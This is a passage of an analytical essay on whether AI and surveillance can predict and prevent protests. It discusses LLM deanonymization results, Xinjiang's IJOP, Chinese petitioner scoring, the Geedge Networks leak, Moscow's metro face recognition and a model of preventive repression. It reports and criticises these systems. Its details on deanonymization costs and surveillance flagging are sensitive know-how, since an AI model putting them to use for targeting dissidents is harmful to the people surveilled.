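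Language models have become much better at linking anonymous accounts to real people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tried to match accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, to LinkedIn profiles after removing names and links. With the cutoff set so that 99 percent of the matches would be correct, an older method found 0.1 percent of the true matches and theirs found 45.1 percent. Most of the improvement came from having a model reason about the most likely candidates. Without that step, searching for similar profiles found only 4.4 percent. A separate agent that searched the web identified 226 of 338 people correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per person.

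At those prices, a detailed look at 10,000 flagged people would cost $10,000 to $40,000, so a government could afford to check everyone on the first list. If it trusted software to do the checking, the bottleneck that Anastasopoulos and Lian describe would be much smaller.

Still, Lermen and colleagues had an easier task than the police would. All the forum users had originally posted links to their LinkedIn profiles, so they were not trying to hide. Every user also had a match to find, and Lermen and colleagues note that if matches are very rare, most guesses will probably be wrong. On a harder task, linking the accounts of people who discussed films in different Reddit communities, the method found only 2.8 percent of matches at the same precision.

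Predicting who will organise a protest next month also differs from finding an account's owner, because the future organiser may not have decided to do it yet. Language models can infer some of that person's beliefs. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) reports that two widely used models could reliably identify people's political alignment from posts on Reddit and Debate.org, even when the discussion was not explicitly political.

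Knowing people's views narrows the search only to a limited extent, because most people who dislike a government never organise anything. If 300,000 of the million people dislike the government, and all ten organisers are among them, a perfect reading of everyone's opinions would raise the base rate from one in 100,000 to one in 30,000. The original screen, applied to those 300,000, would flag about 3,000 innocent people instead of 10,000, and still only 0.3 percent of the people it flagged would be organisers.

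The police would also struggle to find out how accurate their system was. To be 95 percent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 0.001 percent, they would have to test it on about 300,000 people known to be innocent and get no false alarms. With only ten known organisers to test it on, they could not tell whether it caught 99 percent of organisers or 90 percent. And in a country where people hide their views, nobody has a reliable list of innocent people.

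Anastasopoulos and Lian are therefore right that the trade-off will not disappear, but they go too far in treating a huge number of false alarms as guaranteed. The number depends on the quality of the evidence, and evidence about people's intentions is much poorer than evidence about their identities.

### How many false alarms a government can accept

A precision of 0.1 percent may be good enough for choosing whom the police should visit, though it would be absurd for choosing whom to imprison. The first screen flags about 1,010 innocent people for each organiser. If the police only knock on each door and give a warning, the government gains whenever discouraging one organiser is worth more to it than the effort of 1,010 wasted visits. At half an hour each, 10,000 visits would take one officer about two and a half years of working time.

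Anastasopoulos and Lian think the main drawback is resentment. They argue that the protests of November 2022 were fed by grievances over China's covid health codes, which wrongly sent some people into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable appeal. But quarantine is a far heavier burden than a warning, and the protesters were angry about years of lockdowns that affected everyone. The episode shows that arbitrary controls can provoke people, but not whether a brief visit would make an innocent person angry or more cautious, or how angry.

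The arithmetic also changes if protest doesn't depend on a few organisers. Suppose 10,000 of the million people are ready to start or spread a protest, as the studies of peripheral users suggest may happen. The same screen would flag 9,900 of them and 9,900 other people, so its precision would be 50 percent. The police would be right far more often than when looking for ten organisers, but they would have nearly 20,000 people to deal with. Detaining a few dozen of them would achieve little, whereas a movement that depends on ten people is easy to stop once the police find them.

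### Unknown dissidents and known ones

Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when a government already has a suspect and wants to confirm that person's identity or location. They consider this a different kind of task from searching through millions of ordinary citizens. Much of the difference comes from the base rate. Suppose the police have a list of 200 known activists, 50 of whom are planning a protest. The screen that was nearly useless on a million people would flag 49 or 50 of the planners and one or two of the others, so about 97 percent of the people it flagged would be planners.

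A person's identity is also easier to check than their plans. If a metro carries a million passengers in a day, and its cameras wrongly match one in 100,000 of them to a face on the police list, there will be ten false matches. An officer can resolve each one in a minute by asking for identity papers, but no document can show whether somebody is planning a protest.

In 2019 the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who was demonstrating alone. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in 2023 that mass facial recognition without strict legal safeguards violates the right to privacy. Glukhin had already shown his views by protesting in public, so the system only had to identify him.

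A government can sometimes identify likely protesters without predicting anything about them as individuals. In 2022, customers of rural banks in China's Henan province wanted to protest after a corruption scandal put their savings at risk. Local officials reportedly turned the customers' health codes red, which stopped them from travelling. Everybody with that grievance was a depositor, so the officials did not need a model to predict who was likely to protest.

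The friends and colleagues of known activists fall somewhere between those activists and unknown citizens. Gonzalez-Bailon and colleagues cite earlier research showing that recruits to a movement tend to know people who are already involved. Suppose the 200 activists have 30,000 contacts between them, including five of the ten unknown organisers. Screening only the contacts would flag about 300 innocent people and all or nearly all of the five organisers, so precision would be 1.6 percent instead of 0.1 percent. The police would get a much shorter list but miss the five organisers who are not contacts. The distinction between known and unknown people is therefore more gradual than Anastasopoulos and Lian suggest.

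A list of known people and their contacts works best against an opposition that has been active for years. It is less useful when a protest draws people with no political record, as in Leipzig in 1989, where known dissidents were only a small part of the crowd. The list may even mislead officials about who is responsible, as it seems to have done in Egypt.

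## What governments are known to have built and used

The surveillance tools with the clearest record of use against dissent find people the police already know. Governments have also ordered software that is supposed to predict who will protest or where a crowd will form, but most of the public evidence about it comes from its sellers and the officials who requested it.

A brochure or a tender shows what a company offered or an agency wanted, so it counts as evidence of marketing or procurement. Engineers' notes and test results can show that a research prototype exists. A tool counts as deployed if officials ran it on real people. The strongest grade of evidence, documented use against protesters, requires a record of police using the tool to trace, stop or arrest people over a protest. Even such a record doesn't show that the tool's predictions were right.

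### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In July 2009, hundreds of people died in riots in Xinjiang, the region of north-west China where most Uyghurs live. Three engineers who then worked for the regional government told the Associated Press how officials reacted (Kang, 2025: *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick*). Officials decided that the police had missed the danger signs because they could not identify people considered separatists and extremists. They set out to combine records from banks, railways and phone companies, and demanded details of suspects' relatives going back three generations.

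The best-known system in the region is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, which pools data on everyone in Xinjiang and flags some of them for the police. A state-owned military contractor built it. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2019) describes what researchers found when they took apart the mobile app that officials used to connect to it. The app collected data on 36 types of people, including those who had stopped using smartphones and those who didn't socialise with their neighbours. It alerted officials when someone bought petrol for a car registered to another person, or when the system lost track of a phone. The IJOP used such signs to produce lists of people for officials to consider detaining.

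Administrators also sorted people into high, medium and low risk, often with a score out of 100. Kang reports that people lost points for growing a beard, for being between 15 and 55, or for being Uyghur. This is crude profiling. Deducting points from every Uyghur can't distinguish one Uyghur from another, and most people who borrow a car aren't planning unrest.

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) reports that the IJOP sent local officials in southern Xinjiang the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons" between 19 and 25 June 2017.

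| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent them to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not detain them for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put them under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained them as criminal suspects | 706 | 3% |

"Education and training" was the official name for internment camps. About two-thirds of the people flagged therefore lost their freedom within the week. Officials used the flags to decide whom to detain, so this figure measures how closely they followed the system. It is not the system's precision, because it contains no information about what the detainees would have done if left alone.

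The same bulletin lists problems with the data. Some people on the list had moved away, some phones were not registered in their users' real names, and some people had died but others were still using their documents. The regional command told officials to search harder, calling people who were difficult to check "risks within risks". *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), adds that early versions of the IJOP wrongly classified some people as high risk, and that the police had orders to follow it without question.

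An innocent person could also find it hard to get off the list. One man told Human Rights Watch that an alarm went off when he entered a shopping mall a week after his release from detention. He reminded the police that they had let him go because he was innocent, and they advised him to stay away from public places.

A leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees is further evidence that the IJOP was deployed. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) presents the list as proof that the programme selected people arbitrarily. The IJOP certainly ran and helped officials detain people on an enormous scale, but the people it flagged had mostly done lawful things unconnected with protest. Its use is strong evidence of how far a government may go in acting on a score, but not that the score could identify future protesters.

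### Scoring and stopping petitioners

Chinese citizens with a complaint against local officials can petition higher authorities, and many try to do so in Beijing. Local officials want to avoid the embarrassment, and the central government doesn't want angry groups gathering in the capital. The clearest attempts by Chinese police to predict protest have therefore targeted petitioners.

In 2022, police in Tianjin bought software from the camera maker Hikvision that scores petitioners on how likely they are to travel to Beijing. *'An Invisible Cage'* (Mozur, Xiao and Liu, 2022), a New York Times investigation, describes the software using procurement documents. The score draws on a person's family and social ties, past trips and personal circumstances. Officers can record a petitioner's temperament as, for example, "paranoid" or "meticulous", and the software is supposed to raise the risk level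 of people with low social status or a tragedy in their past. The data would train machine-learning models later, so the scores in 2022 seem to have relied largely on hand-written rules.

Rough rules might do fairly well at predicting petitioners' travel, because the police are trying to predict one particular trip that many petitioners have made before. But the evidence for the Tianjin system shows only that it was purchased, and Mozur and colleagues call the new Chinese technologies "largely unproven".

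Other police forces bought alarms that didn't require a score. A product from the company Yitu let officers set their own warnings through a menu, for example when four people with a history of protest entered the same park. Police in Nanning bought software in 2020 that could look for more than three "key persons" checking into the same hotel or nearby ones. "Key persons" are people on police blacklists, which can include petitioners, drug users, people with mental illness and those the police consider political agitators. In more than a hundred of the procurement documents that Mozur and colleagues reviewed, the surveillance targeted people on such lists.

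The evidence that police intercept petitioners is much stronger than the evidence that the software predicts their trips. Kang describes the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who have fought the seizure of their land since 2009. The government receives records of their train tickets, hotel bookings, purchases, calls and messages, and more than a dozen cameras surround their house. They have tried to reach Beijing about 20 times in recent years. Each time masked men grabbed them, often before they had set off.

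With that much surveillance, the police would hardly need a risk score to notice that the Yangs were preparing to travel. Police also did not use the Tianjin software in 2017, when they caught members of a group of fraud victims in Shanghai before the group could buy tickets to the capital. One member suspected that the authorities were reading their messages on WeChat, China's main messaging app.

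Kang describes a larger operation in 2015, when officers used a national policing system called the Golden Shield to identify human rights lawyers and then detained hundreds of them across the country. The lawyers had taken on cases in public, so the police already knew their names but needed to locate them. Kang also cites an estimate, based on official statistics, that at least 55,000 to 110,000 people were under residential surveillance at some point in the past decade.

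Mozur and colleagues point out that all of these systems are hard to judge, because if the police stop a petitioner at the station, nobody can know whether that person would have reached Beijing. A government could find out by letting a random sample of high-scoring petitioners travel and counting how many reach Beijing. Officers have little reason to agree, since their superiors assess them on how quickly they respond to alarms and how well they prevent protests.

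### City Brains and crowd alarms

Chinese police have long wanted to combine the records that different agencies and companies hold. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2017) describes "Police Cloud" systems meant to reveal hidden relationships between people, using sources including purchase and delivery records from large online shops. One account claimed that officers going door to door could cover 40 or 50 households at most, whereas machines now collected data continuously.

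A "City Brain" does something similar for a whole city or district, and handles rubbish collection and parking as well as policing. Ryan and colleagues describe the one in Shanghai's Pudong district, which opened in 2018 and tracks 150 "vital signs" such as emergency calls and park visitor numbers. By 2021 it was reportedly connected to at least 290,000 cameras. Townships have their own platforms beneath it, and villages and housing communities have smaller ones beneath those.

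The link with protest comes from a 2023 procurement document for Zhangjiang, one of the townships. The buyer wanted software that would "monitor crowd gatherings in real time and trigger alarms", which the township could pass up to the City Brain. Baidu, one of China's largest technology companies, won the contract. The specification doesn't define what kind of crowd should set off an alarm, and the software was also meant to detect street vendors and illegally parked cars. Such an alarm would help with responding quickly to a gathering but not with forecasting one.

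Ryan and colleagues warn that officials who adopt these systems and companies that sell them have a motive to exaggerate. They did not examine the claims in their Chinese sources in detail, and they accept that some of the reported capabilities may be marketing and propaganda. Their warning applies to some of their own most striking examples, including a 2020 report in a Ministry of Public Security newspaper that Hangzhou's system recognised a fugitive in the street and that officers arrested him within 17 minutes. The story may well be true, but a police newspaper has no reason to report the system's failures.

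Evidence from company websites is weaker still. Hikvision's technical documents listed "unlawful assembly, procession, demonstration" among the alarms available to police, alongside gambling and fire hazards, according to a Guardian report reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *China*. The listing might mean that the software can recognise a demonstration, or only that an operator can file one under that name. Radio Free Asia's *In China, AI cameras alert police when a banner is unfurled* covers a rival company, Dahua, whose cameras were supposed to detect banners, and a Shanghai police project aimed at 26 "target populations". Dahua and the Shanghai police removed their material after IPVM, a surveillance industry publication, drew attention to it. The removals suggest embarrassment but don't show whether either system worked.

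Since early 2025, many local police forces have announced that they have added the Chinese language model DeepSeek to their systems, often listing risk prediction among its uses. Ryan and colleagues consider this work fairly early and think its main value is probably in sorting large amounts of data and helping officials act quickly. They also found that the government was developing, and in some cases testing, software to analyse public opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, languages that most commercial models handle poorly.

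Some systems have only been proposed. In August 2025, Guizhou Normal University proposed using OpenAI's GPT models as the "core reasoning tool" of a system to predict "social governance incidents", according to China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026). The same month, China's cabinet called for AI "early warning systems" as part of national security. China Media Project links these plans to the "Fengqiao Experience", a Mao-era method of settling conflicts locally before they spread, and suggests that AI may mainly entrench this six-decade-old way of governing.

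The clearest case of China using surveillance technology against protesters came after they had protested. In November 2022, people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper to protest against covid lockdowns. Ryan and colleagues report that the authorities then tracked down even protesters who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police, visited them at home and warned them not to do it again. By then the police had face-recognition cameras, phone trackers and biometric databases. They could use the cameras and trackers to find out who had been in a street on a given evening, but had not been able to use them to stop people from gathering there.

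### The Geedge Networks leak

Vendors' internal papers can be more reliable than their brochures, because engineers writing to each other have less reason to pretend that a product works. In September 2025, 572 gibibytes of internal documents, source code and software from the Chinese company Geedge Networks became public. *Geedge Cases* (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, 2026) uses them to study which websites Geedge's customers censor. Geedge sells a commercial version of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, founded the company in 2018, and it works closely with MESA Lab at the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

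Geedge tested its technology in Xinjiang, but its monitoring there counts as deployment. In 2022 and 2023 it monitored traffic in the region on the networks of China's three largest internet providers, and its analysts wrote weekly reports on which Chinese and foreign apps people were using. *China's VPN Crackdown* (2026), from the Berlin policy institute GPPi, reports that a more centralised system followed.

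The tools for finding dissidents were less mature. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) describes Cyber Narrator, a feature that could graph a person's relationships from their contacts, online groups, apps and websites. Other features would alert officials when a chosen person entered a certain area, changed SIM card or made an international call. The software could also map the locations of a monitored group's members, so that an unusual gathering would stand out.

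Human Rights in China's *Largest Ever GFW Data Leak Exposes China's Online Censorship System* goes further and concludes that operators could "identify and predict" large protests. But it describes the area alerts as still in development and the group surveillance as a "functional design". A map of phones can show people gathering before a protest begins, which might give the police minutes, or perhaps an hour, of warning. Predicting a protest before anyone sets out for it would require other information.

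*China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026), by Brett Benson and Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, analyses the most ambitious project in the leak. According to the paper, minutes and progress reports show Geedge's researchers exploring how large language models could make sense of huge volumes of intercepted data, including location histories, social ties and browsing activity. The researchers discussed linking people's physical movements to their online activity in real time. They wanted profiles of individuals they called "harmful" to help them anticipate what those people might do next and with whom. NDTV, summarising the New York Times's coverage, adds that the online activity included the films people watched and the books they read.

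All this puts the project at the research stage. Benson and Goldstein first write that data can now flag potential threats "before dissent emerges", but later acknowledge that the systems' current capabilities are unclear and that they may be less accurate than their designers hope. The later statement fits their evidence better. They cite no test in which Geedge predicted someone's behaviour and then checked the result, and no arrest that followed from a prediction. NDTV described the company as on the verge of turning a superhero film's plot into reality, which goes well beyond what they found.

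Building these models also required chips that Geedge had trouble getting. The United States banned the export of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia then sold Chinese customers slower versions, such as the A800, until Washington banned those too a year later. In the 2024 part of the leak, Geedge's researchers discuss "GPU limitations". They then moved towards knowledge graphs, an older technique that stores facts about people and their connections without a large model, and looked for ways to get more out of the A800s they already had. Benson and Goldstein conclude that progress appears to have slowed. In *China Aims A.I. at Predicting Who Could Pose a Political Risk*, a New York Times article about their research, Barnes (2026) also reports that Geedge struggled with the technology under the restrictions.

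The researchers' own complaints suggest that the controls probably mattered, but it is harder to judge how much. A knowledge graph is a sensible way to record who knows whom, and a company with plenty of chips might still choose one to save money. Benson and Goldstein also argue for stricter controls, so the finding suits their case.

The most recent documents date from 2024, and conditions have since changed. The United States has approved sales of some more advanced chips to vetted Chinese customers, although Beijing blocked the first large orders because it wanted to encourage domestic production. Police forces can now also use a ready-made model such as DeepSeek instead of training their own. They would still need a great deal of computing power to run it on a whole province's records, but much less for a list of a few thousand key persons.

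### What other governments have bought

Geedge also has foreign customers. InterSecLab, a digital security research group, spent almost a year studying more than 100,000 of the company's documents and identified the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar as customers, along with one other government that it could not name. The Globe and Mail noted that Geedge claims more than 40 "global service providers" on its website but names no country.

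Most of what these governments bought is for controlling the internet. Global Voices reports that Geedge helped Myanmar's military government block 55 apps, including Signal and WhatsApp. Geedge entered Pakistan in 2023, after the Canadian supplier Sandvine left under American pressure, and built on Sandvine's equipment. InterSecLab's researchers believe that officials in Ethiopia, where Geedge began work around 2021, used the system to detect and respond to unrest. That would be the most relevant use, but Global Voices does not describe any particular protest that the system detected.

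The exported product includes some simple profiling. InterSecLab's list of the product's capabilities, which OSnews quotes, includes analysing internet traffic in an area during a protest and giving individual users a reputation score based on what they do online. Such a score might help officials find people who use banned software. Nothing in these accounts indicates that foreign customers received the language-model project that Benson and Goldstein describe.

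Exports can also help the seller improve its tools. Geedge's staff manage clients' systems remotely from China, and InterSecLab found that they shared data about internet users in the client countries with students at MESA Lab. Benson and Goldstein worry about covert access through back doors. They found no evidence of it in the documents, and Geedge would hardly need it for data its employees already handle.

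Kang found that American companies sold billions of dollars' worth of technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance firms over 25 years. After the Xinjiang riots, IBM promoted its products to Chinese officials with the words "Prevent problems before they happen". In the same year it worked with a Chinese defence contractor, Huadi, on a policing system whose blueprint included the aim "Consolidate Communist Party rule". IBM told Kang that any such relationships were old and that it did not know of its older systems being abused. Chinese firms have since replaced some of the American technology and now sell to countries including Iran and Russia.

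### Russia's metro cameras

Moscow provides some of the clearest evidence of a government using a camera network against protesters, including before a protest begins. On 23 August 2019, Nikolay Glukhin rode the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, a jailed activist. Police found pictures of this on Telegram and arrested him in the metro a week later. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration that used a "quickly assembled" object.

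Glukhin argued that the police had used face recognition twice, first to identify him from the pictures and then to find him in the metro. He could not prove it, because Russian law did not require officers to record their use of the technology. The European Court of Human Rights accepted his account in July 2023. The Russian government had not expressly denied it, and the court saw no other good explanation for how the police had found him so quickly. The judges found that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russia had left the Council of Europe in 2022, so the ruling was unlikely to change what its police did.

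After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian police began using face recognition cameras to detain people who had not yet done anything. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and interviewed over two dozen detainees. It reported in 2023 that face recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021, and that police were by then also using it to keep people from protesting. The monitoring group OVD-Info documented more than a hundred preventive detentions in the Moscow metro in 2022, some of them on public holidays when the authorities expected trouble.

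The police made these arrests without an advanced forecast. They knew the date from the calendar, had a list of people who had protested before, and used the cameras to find which station those people were in. The system would not have identified a first-time protester, and many of the people police stopped may have had no plans to protest that day. But it allowed officers to hold a large number of known opponents for a few hours without watching their homes.

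### Egypt and the Gulf states

There is less public evidence from Egypt and the Gulf, and most of it concerns spying on people rather than predicting crowds. In 2014 a leaked tender showed that Egypt's interior ministry was trying to buy software to search social media for a long list of topics, including blasphemy, sarcasm, and calls for demonstrations, sit-ins and illegal strikes. Software that could find such calls would have given the police a tool similar to the planned-protest model in EMBERS. When protests broke out in September 2019, police relied at least partly on a simpler method, stopping people in central Cairo and looking through their phones.

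Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates have made more use of spyware, which gives an operator access to everything on a target's phone. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found in 2021 that attackers had hacked the phones of nine Bahraini activists with Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Citizen Lab attributed some of the attacks to Bahrain's government. In 2016 it had found an attempt to install Pegasus on the phone of Ahmed Mansoor, a well-known Emirati dissident. The authorities arrested him the following year.

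Spyware can give better warning of a protest than any statistical model if the target is organising one, because the operator can read the plans. But it is useless against organisers the government hasn't identified. Both governments chose targets whose views were already public.

### Monitoring in the United States and Britain

Police in democracies also read social media for signs of protest, and freedom-of-information laws and leaks have revealed some of this monitoring. In March 2025 The Intercept, an American investigative news site, published emails showing that the company Dataminr had sent alerts to the Los Angeles police about dozens of protests, mostly over the war in Gaza. About a dozen of the alerts arrived before the protests began. Dataminr searches public posts, so organisers had probably announced these protests in advance. The alerts show that such monitoring works at a basic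 level, though an officer following the same accounts could also have found the announcements.

More recent records concern opposition to artificial intelligence. The Intercept's *Philly Cops Admit That They're Tracking "First Amendment Activity" Critical of AI* (2026) made public a confidential bulletin from a fusion centre in Philadelphia, an office where local, state and federal agencies share intelligence. According to the bulletin, staff reviewed online comments by critics of AI data centres and concluded that the risk of violence by extremists was growing. Attack of the Fanboy reported that WIRED had obtained more than 1,000 leaked pages on similar monitoring by the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security.

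The Philadelphia bulletin contains a vague prediction of "a growing risk" of violence by people ranging from white supremacists to anarchists. It gives no place, date or probability, so nobody could later show that the prediction was wrong. Attacks on data centres are so rare that most of the people whose posts worried the analysts probably posed no danger. These documents show that agencies watch lawful speech, but not that the monitoring gave warning of an attack or led police to stop a protest.

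The British government announced a national police team in July 2025 to monitor social media for signs of disorder and advise local forces. The announcement came after the riots of summer 2024, which followed the murder of three girls in Southport and false claims online about the killer. The police inspectorate for England and Wales found that intelligence assessments had failed to predict the rising disorder. In May 2025 it also reported finding no compelling evidence that any one group had planned or coordinated the riots, and said that most of the offenders were local people. A list of known extremists would therefore have missed many of the rioters. The new team might notice sooner that false claims are spreading, but it would still have to judge which ones would bring people onto the streets.

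### The evidence case by case

| Case | Tool | Evidence grade | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xinjiang | IJOP | Deployment | About 16,400 people detained or sent to camps in one week of 2017; accuracy unknown |
| Tianjin | Travel scores for petitioners | Procurement | None published |
| Jiangsu | Cameras and travel, phone and purchase records | Documented use against petitioners | Repeated interceptions of the Yang family |
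| Pudong | Crowd alarms for the City Brain | Procurement | None published |
| Chinese lockdown protests, 2022 | Cameras, phone trackers, biometric databases | Documented use against protesters | Home visits and warnings afterwards |
| Geedge, China | Profiles to predict "harmful" people's behaviour | Research prototype | Slower progress, probably because of chip shortages |
| Geedge, abroad | Internet filtering and monitoring | Deployment | 55 apps blocked in Myanmar; reported use against unrest in Ethiopia |
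| Moscow | Face recognition in the metro | Documented use against protesters | Glukhin's arrest; more than 100 preventive detentions in 2022 |
| Egypt | Social media searches | Procurement | None published |
| Bahrain and the UAE | Phone spyware | Documented use against known activists | Nine Bahraini activists hacked |
| United States | Social media monitoring | Deployment | Early notice of about a dozen protests in Los Angeles |
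| Britain | National social media team | Government announcement | None published |

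## How a government acts on a forecast

A warning of protest helps a government only if officials can act on it and will accept the consequences. In March 2011 the authorities in Zimbabwe learned that the opposition planned to march. They arrested organisers and sent out riot police, and no march took place. In August 2018, after a disputed election, Zimbabwean soldiers fired on crowds already in the street. *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025) uses the two episodes to illustrate the difference between prevention and suppression, and models when a government will block a protest before it starts.

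### The possible responses

| Response | What officials need to know | Main cost to the government |
|---|---|---|
| Detain organisers | Who they are | Police time, and anger among people who know them |
| Close a square or fill it with police | Place and date | Lost trade, and fewer police elsewhere |
| Delete calls to gather | What people are posting | Loss of the posts as a source of warning |
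| Cut off the internet | Rough place and date | Lost business across the whole area |
| Meet the demand | What people want | Money or a change of policy, and perhaps further demands |
| Wait, and use force if necessary | Nothing in advance | Risk of revolution, bad publicity and sanctions |

Preventive measures range from mild to intrusive. In 2019, Hong Kong cancelled its New Year's fireworks for fear of protests. In November 2021, Cuban security agents and government supporters kept dissidents in their homes to stop a planned protest.

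A government can cut off the internet without knowing much about who is planning what. Feldstein, a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, lists shutdowns among the methods autocrats use to prevent mass demonstrations. They are also a very blunt method; Human Rights Watch titled its 2023 report on shutdowns in India *No Internet Means No Work, No Pay, No Food*.

Deleting calls to gather does much less damage to the economy. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu, 2020) cites King, Pan and Roberts (2013) on how authoritarian governments censor what people write online. But organisers whose posts keep disappearing have good reason to plan in private, where the police will find them harder to follow.

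### When blocking is worth the cost

Andirin and colleagues describe a game with four steps:

1. Chance decides whether citizens are aggrieved. If they are, they want to protest, but only together, and only the opposition can tell them where to meet.
2. The opposition announces a protest openly, plans one secretly, or does nothing. An announcement is free. Secret planning takes effort, such as coordinating across several places, and only the opposition knows how much.
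3. The government sees any announcement and picks up clues about secret plans, for example from informers or intercepted messages. It may also learn for certain that people are aggrieved.
4. The government decides whether to block the protest. In the basic version of the model, blocking always works.

Let *C* be the cost of blocking, *L* the government's loss if a protest happens, and *p* the probability of a protest if the government does nothing. Doing nothing costs *pL* on average, so the government blocks when

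*p* > *C*/*L*.

If a protest would harm the government 20 times as much as blocking the square would, the cutoff is 5 percent. Suppose the government knows that people are aggrieved and starts with a 10 percent chance that the opposition has a secret plan. That is above the cutoff, so with no clues either way it will close the square. A 10 percent chance is odds of 1 to 9, and the cutoff is odds of 1 to 19, so the government will leave the square open only if its clues favour "no plan" by more than 19/9, or about 2 to 1.

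When blocking a protest would harm the government less than the protest itself, the government would block any protest announced openly, because the announcement raises the probability of a protest to 100 percent. The opposition therefore never announces one. It plans in secret if the benefit of a protest, multiplied by the chance of getting past the government, is greater than the effort of planning. A government that would be harmed more by blocking than by the protest never blocks, so an opposition with aggrieved supporters announces its marches.

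An invented example shows how the government and the opposition affect each other. Suppose the clues add up to a score that follows a bell curve. A secret plan raises the average score by 2 standard deviations if the clues are weak and by 4 if they are strong. The burden of planning in secret varies between occasions, following an exponential distribution. When the clues are weak, it is low enough for the opposition to plan on 10 percent of occasions. The government knows each time that people are aggrieved.

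| Out of 1,000 occasions | Weak clues | Strong clues |
|---|---|---|
| Secret plans | 100 | 35 |
| Plans the government blocks | 92 | 34 |
| Times it blocks when nobody had a plan | 239 | 17 |
| Protests that happen | 8 | 1 |
| Total cost to the government | about 500 | about 71 |

When the clues are weak, most of the closures are unnecessary, but they are still worthwhile for the government because closing the square on all 1,000 occasions would cost 1,000.

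Each of the eight protests happened when the government had put the chance at 5 percent or less. The government would have blocked any protest it thought more likely. The protests that occur under a highly preventive government are therefore the ones that were hard to predict. After the 2011 march failed to take place, the Zimbabwean political scientist John Makumbe said he was sure protest would come, and that the state would then "be caught napping".

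This is a second explanation, besides Kuran's hidden preferences, for why revolutions come as a surprise. A historian who studied only the eight protests that happened would conclude that the government's forecasts were useless, though the government had used them to stop 92 others. So the surprise of past revolutions is weaker evidence against forecasting than it seems, at least where governments were trying to block protests.

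### Perfect detection and spontaneous protest

Stronger clues reduce both the number of protests planned and the number that succeed. In the example, the government also closes the square less often, 51 times instead of 331. If it detected every plan, the opposition would stop planning, and there would be no protests and no closures. A country with few protests and few closures could therefore have contented citizens or a government whose detection deters people from planning protests.

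In the model, planning never stops completely when detection is imperfect. If it did, the government would have no reason to take its clues seriously, and a group that could plan easily would get away with it.

The cutoff also depends on how well blocking works. In a more general version of the model, a protest may break out even after the government tries to block it. If this happens 10 percent of the time, the cutoff in the example rises from 5 to 15 percent, because blocking is less likely to prevent a protest. The government would then leave the square open unless it had some evidence of a plan.

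The model is less convincing on spontaneous protest. Andirin and colleagues mention Mohamed Bouazizi, whose self-immolation set off Tunisia's uprising, and Mahsa Amini in Iran, and treat such cases as protests that are very easy to coordinate. But in the model, a plan that is easy to coordinate leaves the same clues as one that is hard to coordinate. When nobody has planned anything, there are no messages to intercept and no meetings for an informer to attend. The model therefore probably makes these protests look easier to detect than they are.

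Andirin and colleagues' model also fits poorly with protests at obvious meeting places. In a supplement, they explain why citizens need the opposition to choose a location. They assume that there are endless possible places and that the government can close any small number of them without effort. A familiar place would therefore be useless to protesters. But in Leipzig in 1989, people met at a familiar place every Monday, and keeping 70,000 of them out of the city centre would have taken effort.

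### Suppression as an alternative

A government that doesn't block a protest can still suppress it. In the second part of the model, a protest may grow into a revolution, and the government suppresses the protest if a revolution seems likely enough. The loss of 20 in the earlier example is then an average over what may follow the protest.

Suppose a government would lose 1,000 in a revolution and 30 by suppressing a protest. It will suppress any protest with more than a 3 percent chance of becoming a revolution. If half of all protests have a 1 percent chance and the rest have a 20 percent chance, the government leaves the first group alone, at an expected loss of 10 each, and suppresses the second, losing 30 each. Its average loss is 20 per protest.

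If foreign sanctions doubled the government's loss from suppressing a protest to 60, it would still suppress the dangerous half, but its average loss from a protest would rise to 35. The cutoff for blocking would fall from 5 percent to about 3 percent, so the government would close squares on weaker evidence. Sanctions that punish only visible violence can therefore lead a government to block more protests before they start. If the loss from blocking rose instead, more protests would take place and the government would suppress more of them.

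Andirin and colleagues give examples that fit this concern. The United States expressed concern about Zimbabwe's arrests in 2011 but imposed new sanctions after the shootings in 2018. It also imposed sanctions on Cuba over violence against protesters in July 2021, but not over the house confinements that November.

Ritter and Conrad's *Preventing and Responding to Dissent* (2016) provides related evidence from African provinces and American states. It uses rainfall, which affects whether people go out, to help separate the effect of protest on repression from the effect of repression on protest. Where governments repressed dissent in advance, protest had no significant effect on whether they then used force. Governments that did not repress in advance were more likely to repress afterwards. This pattern is consistent with substitution between preventive and responsive repression, although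 it doesn't show that any particular government switched from one to the other.

A ruler may also allow a protest for political reasons. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) argues that people who benefit from a regime have little incentive to defend it while it seems safe. Allowing an opposition that threatens them gives them a reason to fight back, which can improve the ruler's chances of survival. In the model, only rulers with a moderate capacity to repress take this gamble, while those who can repress all political action do so. The paper adds that even a moderate change in capacity can drastically change policy, so a somewhat better forecasting system might lead a fairly tolerant ruler to ban protest altogether.

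### Evidence from security alerts

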